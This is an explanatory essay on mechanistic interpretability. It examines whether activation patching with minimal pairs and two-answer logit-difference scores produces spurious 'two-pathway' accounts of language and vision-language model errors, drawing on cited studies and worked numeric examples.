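# Does contrastive activation patching create two-pathway explanations of model errors?

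## Activation patching and the two-pathway account of errors

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network matter for a given behavior. A researcher runs the network on two similar inputs, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention, or causal mediation analysis.

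Some researchers use activation patching to explain why a model gives a wrong answer when it can give the right one in other circumstances. They report two groups of internal components, one that favors the right answer and a stronger one that favors the wrong answer. This explanation is simple and suggests weakening the stronger group as a repair. But it also resembles the experiment behind it, which typically compares two inputs and scores the result on two answers. Whether the two groups are in the model or are an artifact of this design depends on details of the method.

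### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and score every token in their vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer's interior in terms that later patching studies also use. Each position in the text has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token at that position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

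Attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks both write to the residual stream. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. A head's basic action is to move information by reading from the stream at one token's position and writing to it at another's. An MLP block transforms the contents of each position separately. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers favour partly because so many others have studied it, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. A component is any part whose output a researcher can replace, from a single head to a whole layer.

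After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into one raw score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Adding 1 to every logit would not change the probabilities, so a single logit means little by itself. Researchers therefore often use the logit difference, which is the model's logit for one answer minus its logit for another.

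### One prompt, step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with the sentence "The Colosseum is in", which a competent model completes with "Rome". The sentence is in English, concerns a particular landmark and states a location. Deleting an activation could change the answer by disrupting any of this information. To isolate the landmark, the researcher pairs the sentence with "The Louvre is in", which has the same language and grammar but should be completed with "Paris".

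The Colosseum sentence is the clean prompt and the Louvre sentence is the corrupted prompt, and the two form a minimal pair. "Clean" means only that this is the prompt on which the model's behaviour needs explaining, so in a study of errors the clean prompt may well be the one the model gets wrong.

The experiment then takes three runs, as Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out. The researcher runs the clean prompt and saves the activations, runs the corrupted prompt and records the output, and finally runs the corrupted prompt again with one component's activation overwritten by its saved clean value. Suppose the component is the output of one MLP block in the middle of the network. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

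| Run | Logit for "Rome" | Logit for "Paris" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ("The Colosseum is in") | 16 | 11 | +5 |
| Corrupted ("The Louvre is in") | 10 | 13 | −3 |
| Patched (Louvre prompt, one MLP output from the Colosseum run) | 14 | 11 | +3 |

The patching effect is the change that the replacement makes, here 3 − (−3) = 6. Zhang and Nanda divide it by the whole distance between the clean and corrupted runs:

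normalised effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted) = 6 / 8 = 0.75

where LD stands for logit difference. A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean behaviour completely. The researcher repeats the third run for every component of interest and ends up with a map of the network. Another component, say an attention head, might move the difference only from −3 to −2, a normalised effect of about 0.13. The model would still answer "Paris", and a test of accuracy would record no effect at all, though the head did push toward "Rome". Such graded contributions are common. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that many components usually contribute to a model's performance and that no single one decides it, which is their main reason for preferring a continuous score while exploring.

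They prefer the logit difference in particular because it fits the additive structure of the residual stream. A component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 always adds 1 to the difference in favour of the other name. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. The difference also cancels whatever raises both answers equally, such as a component that raises the logits of all city names. This helps explain why the model preferred "Rome" to "Paris", but a full account of the answer would also need to include those components.

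### Noising, denoising and ablation

The example above is denoising, in which the researcher puts clean activations into the corrupted run and looks for what restores the clean behaviour. In noising, the researcher instead puts the Louvre activation into the Colosseum run and looks for what breaks. If the logit difference fell from +5 to +1, the block would account for half of the eight-point gap.

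Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron raises the logit for "Prize" when both words are present there. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising either the head or the neuron breaks the circuit. Denoising the head alone does not restore the answer, because "Peace" is still missing. Only denoising the neuron restores it, because the patched activation already includes the results of the earlier steps.

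The result reverses when two components do the same job in parallel. Denoising finds both, because restoring either one restores the answer, but noising either one alone has no effect while the other still works. A study that reports only one direction can therefore miss components that the other would find.

Ablation is older and cruder than activation patching. Zero ablation replaces an activation with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset, which is slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Neither needs a second prompt, but both remove all the information the component carried about the input, so a drop in performance shows that some of that information mattered without showing which part. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a matched corrupted prompt because it changes one property of the input and holds the rest fixed. A secondary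 reason they give is that ablation tends to push the network further from the states it reaches on ordinary text.

Gaussian noise sits between these methods. It is a form of denoising in which the researcher corrupts the prompt by adding random numbers to the encodings of the key tokens, instead of writing a second prompt, and then restores clean activations one at a time. Zhang and Nanda compared it with swapping the landmark for another of the same kind, using factual prompts and GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. Noise gave a clear peak in MLP effects around layer 16, while the swap gave no salient peak there. Across their settings, the peak under noise was two to five times as high.

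On a second task, in which the model must work out which of two people received something, patching identified different attention heads under the two corruptions. With noise, one head that earlier work had found helpful looked harmful. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the network's internal mechanisms by giving them inputs unlike those they normally receive. They call their evidence tentative and do not claim that results from noise are illusory.

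A swapped prompt such as "The Louvre is in" provides a rival answer, "Paris", but a prompt corrupted with noise does not. Zhang and Nanda therefore had to use the rival answer from the swapped prompt to compute a logit difference for noised prompts. Choosing which inputs to contrast is thus separate from choosing which answers to contrast, even though a minimal pair usually settles both.

### What a two-pathway explanation claims

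GPT-2 small correctly completes "iPhone was developed by" with "Apple", but it favours "Google" when the prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested 10,000 prompts of this form, all built on facts that the model completes correctly without the false statement. The model favoured the false answer over the true one in 96% of them.

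In a two-pathway explanation of the error, one set of components retrieves "Apple" from what the model learned in training, while another copies "Google" from the prompt. Both write to the residual stream, and the copying set writes more strongly. To count as a pathway, a set of components must carry out one computation together, distinct from what the rest of the network is doing. Having effects of the same sign is not enough. Under this explanation, the right answer is present but outweighed, so weakening the copying set should make the model answer "Apple". This would not happen if the error had another cause, such as a fact the model never learned or a single set of components that arrives at the wrong answer.

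Recent studies have used activation patching to build two-pathway accounts of model errors. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, examined five models that answer questions about pictures and sometimes say an object is present when it is not. They added Gaussian noise to the image tokens, restored one component at a time, and scored the result by the logit difference between the correct and incorrect answers.

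Components with a larger effect on questions the model answered correctly went into a "visual grounding pathway", and those with a larger effect on questions it answered wrongly went into a "hallucination pathway". *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar opposition between whole types of block in text models. Its experiments patched activations from runs a model gets right into runs it gets wrong. Late attention layers restored the right answer, and late MLP blocks corrupted it.

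### The charge

Against this whole family of explanations one can bring a charge of circularity. Laid out as an argument, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Patching between two inputs detects only what differs between them.
2. A score on two answers gives every detected component a side.
3. The sides are not stable units: a component may change its role when the prompts change.
4. The real causes of errors are redundant and spread over many components.
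5. Therefore the two-pathway picture comes from the design of the experiment.

The claim about differences between inputs is close to a description of the method. If the researcher had paired the Colosseum sentence with its Italian translation, the same procedure would have located the components that track language, and *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) accepts that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". The claim about sides is almost a matter of arithmetic, because any nonzero change in a difference is either positive or negative. How unstable the sides are and how widely the causes are spread are empirical questions.

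The evidence on stability is mixed. Dotsinski and Thakur (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings of Ortu and colleagues but found that heads were much less specialised in the larger Llama 3.1 8B. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) notes general agreement that heads favouring the true answer exist, but disagreement about how they work.

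Even if all four premises are true to some extent, the conclusion does not follow. The score sorts components into two groups whether or not the model has two pathways, but the model may still have two. The sorting would undermine the explanation only if the members of each group had nothing else in common, which can be tested, for instance on new prompts or with interventions that played no part in the sorting. Redundancy does not in itself count against pathways either. Ten heads that each copy "Google" from the prompt are redundant with one another but could still form one pathway. A narrow comparison between inputs misses whatever the two runs share, which makes an explanation incomplete, but missing other contributors does not mean the method created the two it found.

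Critics need stronger evidence to show that contrastive activation patching creates two-pathway explanations. They must show that a study's design would also produce a finding of two opposed pathways in a model that has none, or that the pathways disappear under a reasonable change of design. Either result would discredit that study's explanation but would not automatically apply to studies with other designs. These designs differ more than the shared vocabulary of competing mechanisms suggests.

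Several of the best-known two-mechanism accounts began without a corrupted prompt. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models a false capital city and looked for heads that favoured either the false answer or the memorised one. They multiplied each head's output by the vocabulary directions for the two cities and subtracted one result from the other. This technique, called logit attribution, measures a component's direct contribution from a single run. Ortu and colleagues likewise subtracted the logit that each block adds for the true answer from the logit it adds for the false one. They then scaled up selected attention weights to see whether this favoured the true answer.

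In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) first knocked out blocks and attention links by setting them to zero. They then used gradients, with the prompt unchanged, to score each head by how much more sensitive the model's loss was to it with one answer as the target than with the other. They used path patching only to choose which heads to remove. This variant of activation patching isolates the effect of a replaced activation along chosen connections. For the corrupted prompt, they replaced the false capital with a placeholder.

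The contrast between inputs cannot have produced the two-sided account in these studies, because the account came before any corrupted prompts were used. The task itself contrasted two answers throughout, since a prompt that states a false capital creates that contrast before anyone measures a component. The study of image models by Liu and colleagues uses both contrasts, a noised input and a score on two answers, so a fault in either could distort its result. An objection to two-answer scores therefore applies to both the image study and the earlier work on facts and context, but an objection to minimal pairs largely does not affect the earlier work.

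## What a minimal pair can and cannot detect

The study of image models depends on a comparison between inputs, as does most work that uses patching to look for a circuit. A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and of the connections between them, that carries out some task. The choice of comparison determines which components can appear in the result, and the arithmetic of patching shows why.

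### The patching effect as a formula

Let x be the clean prompt, x′ the corrupted prompt, and a(x) the activation of one component on prompt x. In the noising direction, the component's patching effect is

effect = LD(x, with a(x) replaced by a(x′)) − LD(x)

where LD is again the logit difference. Measuring this exactly takes a separate run of the model for every component. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe a common shortcut that scores all the components at once:

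effect ≈ gradient × [a(x′) − a(x)]

The gradient is the rate at which LD changes as the activation changes. The calculation multiplies the change in activation by the gradient, entry by entry, and adds up the products. Researchers call this attribution patching, or edge attribution patching (EAP) when they score the connections (edges) between components. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input, because the gradient at a single point can be a poor guide to the effect of a large change.

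Suppose a component's activation is (1.0, 2.0) on the clean prompt and (1.0, 0.5) on the corrupted one, and the gradient of the score with respect to that activation is (4.0, 0.8). The estimated effect of patching is 4.0 × 0 + 0.8 × (−1.5) = −1.2. If the score is linear in the activation, the first entry adds 4.0 to the clean score and the second adds only 1.6. But the first entry does not affect the estimate, because it is the same on both prompts.

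If the whole activation is the same on both prompts, the effect is exactly zero. This is true of the full experiment as well as the approximation, because patching in either direction would overwrite the activation with an identical copy. A component could add ten points to the wrong answer and still score zero, provided it added the same ten points on the corrupted prompt.

Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", which should lead to "Germany" and "America". Patching between them finds components that respond to Merkel or to Biden. It does not find components that detect a political leader, or that make the model answer with a country, because these do the same thing in both runs. If a model answered "Berlin" and "Washington" instead, we would suspect the components that make it answer with a country, but this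 pair of prompts could not expose them because the fault would be present in both runs.

### What each corruption locates

A researcher can usually alter a prompt in several ways, and each alteration identifies different components. Heimersheim and Nanda show this for the indirect-object task, a standard test in which the model must complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". The table below adapts their list, giving the three names in order of appearance.

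| Change to the prompt | Names in order | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean prompt) | John, Mary, John | |
| Substitute new names, keep the structure | Alice, Bob, Alice | Where the model represents the names |
| Change who gives the milk | John, Mary, Mary | The recipient's name and position |
| Exchange the two names throughout | Mary, John, Mary | The recipient's name, but not the position |
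| Bring in a third person as the giver | John, Mary, Alice | Components that depend on a name being repeated |
| Replace every name with a different one | Alice, Bob, Charlie | All the relevant components |

Suppose an attention head tracks only the position of the recipient's name in the first sentence. When the researcher swaps the names throughout, the recipient is still the second person mentioned, so the head's output stays the same and patching it has no effect. When Mary gives the milk instead, the recipient becomes the first person mentioned, and patching the head does have an effect. A researcher who used only the swap might conclude that the model finds the recipient by name alone, and would have no sign of the missed head.

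### Five components and two stories

The same thing can happen in the explanation of an error. Suppose an imaginary model gives a wrong answer, and five components contribute to its right-minus-wrong score. For simplicity, each component writes directly to the output without reading from the others, so their contributions add up. The researcher has two corrupted prompts, both with the same right answer as the clean one.

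| Component | Clean prompt | Corruption 1 | Effect of patching | Corruption 2 | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.0 | 0.0 | +3.0 | −3.0 | 0 |
| B | +2.0 | +0.5 | −1.5 | +2.0 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| D | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| E | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Total | −1.2 | +0.3 | +1.5 | +0.6 | +1.8 |

Both corruptions repair the answer. With Corruption 1, the researcher finds that A pushes toward the wrong answer and B pushes against it. With Corruption 2, the researcher finds that C and D push toward the wrong answer and E pushes against it a little. These findings are all correct, and A, C and D do all favour the wrong answer on the clean prompt. The researcher's mistake is to conclude, in each case, that no other components matter.

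The stories also differ in how much of the error they cover. On the clean prompt, A and B together contribute −1.0 of the −1.2 total, and C, D and E contribute the remaining −0.2. So the story about C, D and E accounts for the whole 1.8-point gap between the two prompts but only a sixth of the score that made the answer wrong. A researcher who checked only that the effects added up to the gap would miss this.

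However, a minimal pair need not yield two sides. Suppose a third corruption changed only A, from −3.0 to −1.5. The total would be +0.3, the same as under Corruption 1, but the explanation would contain only A, with no opposing component. The corrupted prompt determines which components appear, but whether they appear on opposite sides depends on the model and on the two-answer score that sorts them by sign.

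### How much the results change in practice

Components in real networks depend on one another's outputs, so only experiments can show how much the choice of prompts changes the result. Zhang and Nanda made an early measurement in 2023, comparing Gaussian noise with swapped names on 500 indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

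With probability as the score, the swap detected one of the three heads that copy the recipient's name to the output, but neither of the two heads that register a repeated name. Noise detected one of the repeated-name heads and none of the name-copying heads. Every head that either corruption detected belonged to a circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand.

Their factual test used 145 pairs of prompts and patched five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time. Noise gave a sharper peak than the swap in that test, but the swap gave the sharper peak for some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, so noise does not always exaggerate.

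*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied edge attribution patching to GPT-2 on the indirect-object task and changed only the names in the prompts, for example from John and Mary to Alice and Bob. The task stayed the same and the method has no random element, but the circuits changed, and they overlapped less as the researchers kept more connections. Chen and colleagues argue that if the task had a single privileged mechanism, the method should have found the same circuit each time.

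Importance scores may vary partly because a gradient only approximates the effect of a patch, but approximation cannot be the whole cause. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a study of copying discussed in the next part, EAP-IG circuits as small as those from a more exact method recovered only 2 to 15% of the accuracy of the larger models, which gives some reason to suspect the approximation. However, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that scores vary from one input to the next even under exact patching, on the indirect-object task and on a task about picking a larger number, both in GPT-2 small.

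Some of this variation is sampling noise, which better estimates can reduce. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) starts from the finding that EAP-IG returns different circuits when researchers draw a fresh set of prompts from the same source. It proposes a modified method whose circuits are more stable and about equally faithful to the model. Its experiments still treat each prompt template separately, on the grounds that different templates activate distinct circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) also notes that substituting equivalent examples, or adding and removing a few, can change the circuit substantially.

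The baseline also matters. Chen and colleagues ran a pruning method called ACDC, which tests connections one by one and removes those that make little difference. When they replaced removed connections with activations from corrupted prompts, the circuits averaged about 353 connections. When they used zeros with the same cut-off, the average was about 2,195. The formula gives a reason to expect an increase, since zeros also expose contributions that are the same on both prompts. But zeros disrupt the network more, so the extra connections are not simply the ones the minimal pair had hidden.

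Li and Subramani raise the concern that a minimal pair can also detect components that are not specific to the task. They built circuits for six tasks in five models from 1,000 examples per task, each paired with a minimally altered counterpart that had a different answer. For every example, they kept the 10% of components with the highest scores. Under EAP-IG, components that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit, so the circuits were consistent within a task. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit.

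These circuits consisted largely of MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were MLP blocks, which Li and Subramani suspect do general-purpose work. Such a block can score highly without being specific to the contrast under study, because its output changes whenever its input does. Patching detects only what differs between two inputs, but those differences include much that the researcher did not mean to study.

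The pattern reversed when Li and Subramani scored individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. Removing a task's own circuit did 29.4 points more damage than removing another task's, but neurons that recurred in half the examples covered only 3.9% of each example's circuit. The scoring method also affected which components were in a circuit. On the same task, whole-component circuits from two methods overlapped by only 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

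### Different circuits, the same computation

This kind of variation would undermine circuit research if every new circuit meant a new mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) tests whether different circuits imply different mechanisms, using a simple copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, and should then produce the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated words with random ones.

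The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common in the training data, and added a mixed control. They extracted three circuits for each of these five conditions in each of five models from Pythia, a family of openly available language models, for a total of 75 circuits. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and in most of the models the circuits for rarer words were larger. These results alone could suggest that the models have specialised mechanisms for rare words.

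Functional tests did not support such a report. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuit raised accuracy on the other bands by 81 to 97% as much as on their own. A core of connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model except the smallest, which was poor at the task. When the researchers inserted internal states from prompts in one band into prompts in another in those larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the misleading structural difference "phantom specialization". They argue that when several connections would serve equally well, small differences between inputs can determine which ones remain after pruning.

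To rule out the possibility that such tests always find one mechanism, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the opening word, the model had to either copy from the prompt or ignore it and use a memorised table. In six of the models, direct ablation showed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLP blocks. The same extraction procedure then found circuits with an overlap of 0.79 within a rule and 0.21 between rules. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

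That result matters for the charge of circularity because comparing clean and corrupted prompts revealed one mechanism in one setting and two in another, where independent ablations had already confirmed that there were two. But these were four-layer models, and the researchers kept only those in which the two rules depended on visibly separate parts. A large model that learned both rules from ordinary text may not separate them so cleanly.

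The negative result has limits too. The tests could reliably detect an accuracy advantage only if it was at least about 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. The clean and corrupted prompts are also identical until the five words repeat, so replacing activations at earlier positions could not have any effect, even though the model needs those earlier words to find the target. The researchers found a small advantage, 0.016 to 0.029, for connections tested on their own band. It disappeared when they replaced activations with zeros instead of values from corrupted prompts. They think the corruption caused it, but using zeros also reduced the larger models' accuracy to near chance, so any advantage would have been hard to detect.

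The case for separate mechanisms is stronger when prompts differ in structure as well as vocabulary. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Franco and others in which circuits for individual indirect-object prompts fell into families by template. The study did not test whether the circuit from one family also worked for the others, so it does not show whether the families compute the answer differently.

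Chen and colleagues searched for a second circuit while penalizing the reuse of connections from the first. On the indirect-object task, the two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the pair. Each circuit chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. Across twenty such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

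The shared connections can be important even when overlap is low. With only those 11 connections, the model still picked the right name more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Three of them seemed essential because a search that excluded them found no accurate circuit for the whole task. But when the researchers split the prompts by the order of the names, the search found an accurate circuit for each half without them.

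*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports evidence against the idea that the many circuits are versions of one mechanism. It describes its circuits as more stable than random ones of the same size but functionally uncorrelated. Their Cohen's kappa is 0.0146, which means almost no agreement beyond chance. Bayat Makou and colleagues, by contrast, found that pairs of circuits agreed 78 to 93% of the time on whether the model got an example right.

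The two figures conflict less than they seem to. If two circuits are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of examples by chance, so high raw agreement is compatible with a kappa of zero. In the copying task, the stronger evidence for a common mechanism is the transfer of connections and internal states between bands. *Explanation Multiplicity* also varies eight analytic choices, including the corruption, the score, the circuit size and the prompt wording, so its result does not isolate the influence of corrupted prompts.

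### "Why this answer rather than that one?"

A defender of minimal pairs can reply that explanations always leave things out in this way. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that a why-question implies a contrast, even when the speaker does not state it. Someone who asks "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may want to know why he ate it instead of throwing it away, or why he ate an apple instead of a pear, and these questions have different answers.

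Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) proposes that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we should cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second. Suppose Jones has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Smith does not. If Smith never had syphilis, then Jones's syphilis can explain why he rather than Smith has paresis, even though most people with syphilis never develop paresis. The explanation doesn't need to mention what both men share, such as a bloodstream.

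On this view, a researcher is right to leave out components that behave the same on both prompts. The model needs them to answer, but they don't explain why its answers differ.

The reply is correct about the principle, but a patching study contrasts prompts as well as answers, and a component can matter to one contrast without mattering to the other. A component that behaves identically on both prompts cannot explain why the model answers "Google" on one and "Apple" on the other. It may still favour "Google" over "Apple", and if it does, it is part of the reason for the error.

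In the five-component example, A and B behave the same on both prompts under Corruption 2, so an explanation of why the model errs on one prompt and not the other rightly omits them. But A and B also supply −1.0 of the −1.2 by which the model prefers the wrong answer, so omitting them would leave out most of the explanation for why it gives the wrong answer rather than the right one.

The reply therefore works when a researcher asks about the difference between two prompts, uses a corrupted prompt on which the model behaves differently, and keeps the difference in the conclusion, as in "Adding the false statement makes the model answer 'Google', and these heads transmit its influence". A conclusion that leaves out the corrupted prompt, such as "the model answers 'Google' because the copying heads outweigh the recall heads", is an explanation of the error itself. It is a claim about the sum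 of contributions on the clean prompt, which a difference between prompts cannot establish alone. Supporting it requires measuring what the components contribute on that prompt, for example with the logit attribution that Yu, Ortu and their colleagues used.

Noise also sets up a contrast that few people would choose. In the image study by Liu and colleagues, the patches measure how restoring image information changes the answer. Someone who asks why a model reported an absent object usually wants to know why it failed on this image when it succeeds on others, or why it said "yes" rather than "no". The noised run alone is not enough to explain either.

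A single minimal pair may even hide one of two real pathways. Suppose the clean prompt says "iPhone was developed by Google" and the corrupted prompt replaces "Google" with a meaningless placeholder. Heads that copy the company name will behave differently on the two prompts. Components that recall "Apple" from the word "iPhone" should behave much the same on both, insofar as they respond only to that word, and will score close to zero. The researcher would find only the copying pathway, and would need a separate comparison that changes the product to find the other.

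### Using several corruptions

Heimersheim and Nanda accordingly advise researchers to test a range of corrupted prompts and keep track of what each one changes. They recommend narrow changes for exploration. If the two prompts differ only in a name, a component with a large effect probably tracks something connected with that name, whereas changing the whole sentence would leave many possibilities open. Narrow changes also help with a practical imbalance between the two directions of patching. Denoising tends to detect too little, because restoring one component rarely repairs a badly damaged run, while noising tends to detect too much.

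For confirmation, they instead recommend using a wide set of prompts that varies everything the proposed circuit is supposed to handle, noising every component outside the circuit, and checking that the model still shows the behaviour.

At this stage, the corruption must be wide enough to change the components being noised. Suppose a researcher tests the explanation that A outweighs B by keeping A and B at their clean values and noising C, D and E. Under Corruption 1, C, D and E have the same values as on the clean prompt, so the total stays at −1.2 and the error persists whether or not the explanation is right. With their values from Corruption 2, the total becomes −3.0 + 2.0 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.8 = +0.6. The error disappears, which shows that A and B do not produce it on their own. The explanation based on C, D and E also fails, because noising A and B with Corruption 1 raises the total to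 +0.3.

To combine the results of several runs, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the connections that recur in most extractions. This makes sense when the runs repeat one contrast on fresh samples. In their copying task, only 1 to 2% of the connections specific to one frequency band appeared in all three extractions, so most of them were probably noise. The same rule would do harm across different contrasts. The two explanations of the five components have no component in common, so keeping only the components found under both corruptions would leave nothing. A complete account of the error has to include components that appear consistently under one corruption and never under another, since changing the corruption is meant to reveal them.

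## How a score built on two answers sorts components into two groups

The corrupted prompt determines which components a patching study can find. Patching a component can only raise the logit difference between the two answers, lower it or leave it unchanged, so the score assigns each component that changes it to one answer or the other. A study that finds more than a handful of components can therefore nearly always report one group for each answer, whatever the model is doing.

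### What chance would produce

Suppose that each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small moves the logit difference by an independent amount, equally likely to be positive or negative. About 72 heads would fall on each side. The standard deviation is 6, so a split more uneven than 60 to 84 would be rare. A researcher who kept only the ten largest effects would find all ten on one side with probability 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. In the other 511 cases, the researcher would see two opposed groups even though the effects are independent.

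The calculation assumes independence and even odds. Both are simplifications, because real heads take one another's outputs as input and a trained model usually favours the right answer. Still, the calculation shows that the existence of two groups alone is very weak evidence for two pathways.

Large opposing contributions also occur when a model makes no error. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) split the logit of a model's chosen token into contributions from individual MLP neurons and single dimensions of attention heads. Across 18 models, the contributions pushing away from the chosen token added up to a median of seven times the net push toward it. In a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, the ratio was twenty.

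This opposing mass was spread thinly over much of the network, and Oskin attributes it to the layers' work of carrying and organising the residual stream rather than to a rival circuit. These figures concern one token's logit, so the ratios may not hold for the difference between two logits. Still, the figures came from ordinary, fairly confident predictions, so finding components that push against an answer does not by itself reveal a mechanism for errors.

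### What the sign leaves out

The members of a pathway must act together, and the sign of a patching effect doesn't show whether they do. Two heads that each add 1 to the score when restored alone might add 2 when restored together, or only 1 if the later head passes on what the earlier one supplied. A researcher has to patch them together to find out.

The sign also doesn't show what a component computes or where it gets its information. In the iPhone example, one head might raise "Apple" because it retrieves the fact, and another might lower "Google" because that word has already appeared in the prompt. Both would have a positive effect on the "Apple" minus "Google" score. Similarly, of two heads that favour "Google", one could use the company name and the other the word "Redefine".

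A patch that damages the model can also have a positive effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability. If a patch merely disrupts the model and so flattens its output, it will lower the wrong answer's probability and raise the logit difference. They advise checking the two answers separately.

A component may have parts that favor opposite answers. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* splits each attention head into a part that draws on the image and a part that draws on the text, and reports conflicts between the two parts of the same head. If the image part contributed +3 and the text part −2, the whole head would score +1, which would hide the conflict.

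Sorting components by the sign of their score also can't separate more than two mechanisms. *Intervene-All-Paths* (Qian, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations in image models to three interacting pathways, whose importance varies with the format of the answer. A sort by sign would have to divide the components of all three between two groups.

### Sorting the errors of image models

The study by Liu and colleagues is a good test case because it reports enough detail to check. It uses POPE, a benchmark that asks questions such as "Is there a refrigerator in the image?" According to *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026), the adversarial version asks about absent objects that often appear with what is in the picture, such as skis in a snowboarding scene. Half of its 3,000 questions have the answer "yes" and half "no". An object hallucination is a "yes" about an object that isn't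 there.

Liu and colleagues tested each of five models on 1,000 of these questions. They added noise to the image tokens at three times the tokens' standard deviation, which reduced accuracy to about 50%. They then restored one attention layer or MLP block at a time and divided each patching effect by the total effect, which is the clean run's score minus the noised run's.

They next divided the questions by outcome and compared each component's effects on correct answers and on hallucinations. Their measure was Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values:

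d = (mean effect on correct answers − mean effect on hallucinations) / standard deviation

The circuit included components with an absolute value of d above 0.3 and a difference that was statistically significant after a correction for testing many components. Components with positive d formed the "visual grounding pathway" and those with negative d the "hallucination pathway".

This procedure selected between 26 and 48 components per model, and both groups had members in every model. Random assignment would almost always produce this result. If each component were independently and equally likely to fall in either group, all 26 components in the smallest circuit would land in the same group only about once in 34 million cases. All the splits except InternVL3-8B's are within two standard deviations of an even split. InternVL3-8B's is clearly uneven, with 21 grounding and 6 hallucination components.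 The significance tests show that individual components behave differently on right and wrong answers, but they do not test whether the components form two units.

Liu and colleagues repeated the selection with cut-offs of 0.25 and 0.35 and again found both groups in all five models, with at least five components in each. Every cut-off uses the same rule about sign, so these repeats test the size of the groups but not the sorting.

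The depth of the components could be better evidence because it wasn't used to sort them. Hallucination components were concentrated in early layers and at the two ends of the network, while grounding components were concentrated in the middle and later layers. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference in this pattern between models, but a test on groups this small could easily miss one. The models' layer-by-layer profiles barely resembled each other, and no correlation between them exceeded 0.33 in absolute value.

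Liu and colleagues describe the errors in the division by outcome as false "yes" answers, but their numbers suggest that missed objects may have been included. The error rates at this stage were 12.6 to 15.9%, close to the models' overall error rates in the later intervention tests (11.5 to 15.2%) and often far from their rates of false "yes" answers in those tests (5.0 to 18.4%). LLaVA-v1.6, for example, had an error rate of 13.4% at this stage but a false "yes" rate of 5.0% in the later tests. If the errors did include missed objects, LLaVA's "hallucination pathway" is based largely on cases in which the model failed to notice an object in the picture.

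Some of the answers counted as errors may also have been correct. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled the benchmark's images and found many labelling mistakes, mostly on questions whose official answer was "yes". Correcting the labels slightly reduced the number of false "yes" answers on the adversarial questions, so this problem is probably small here.

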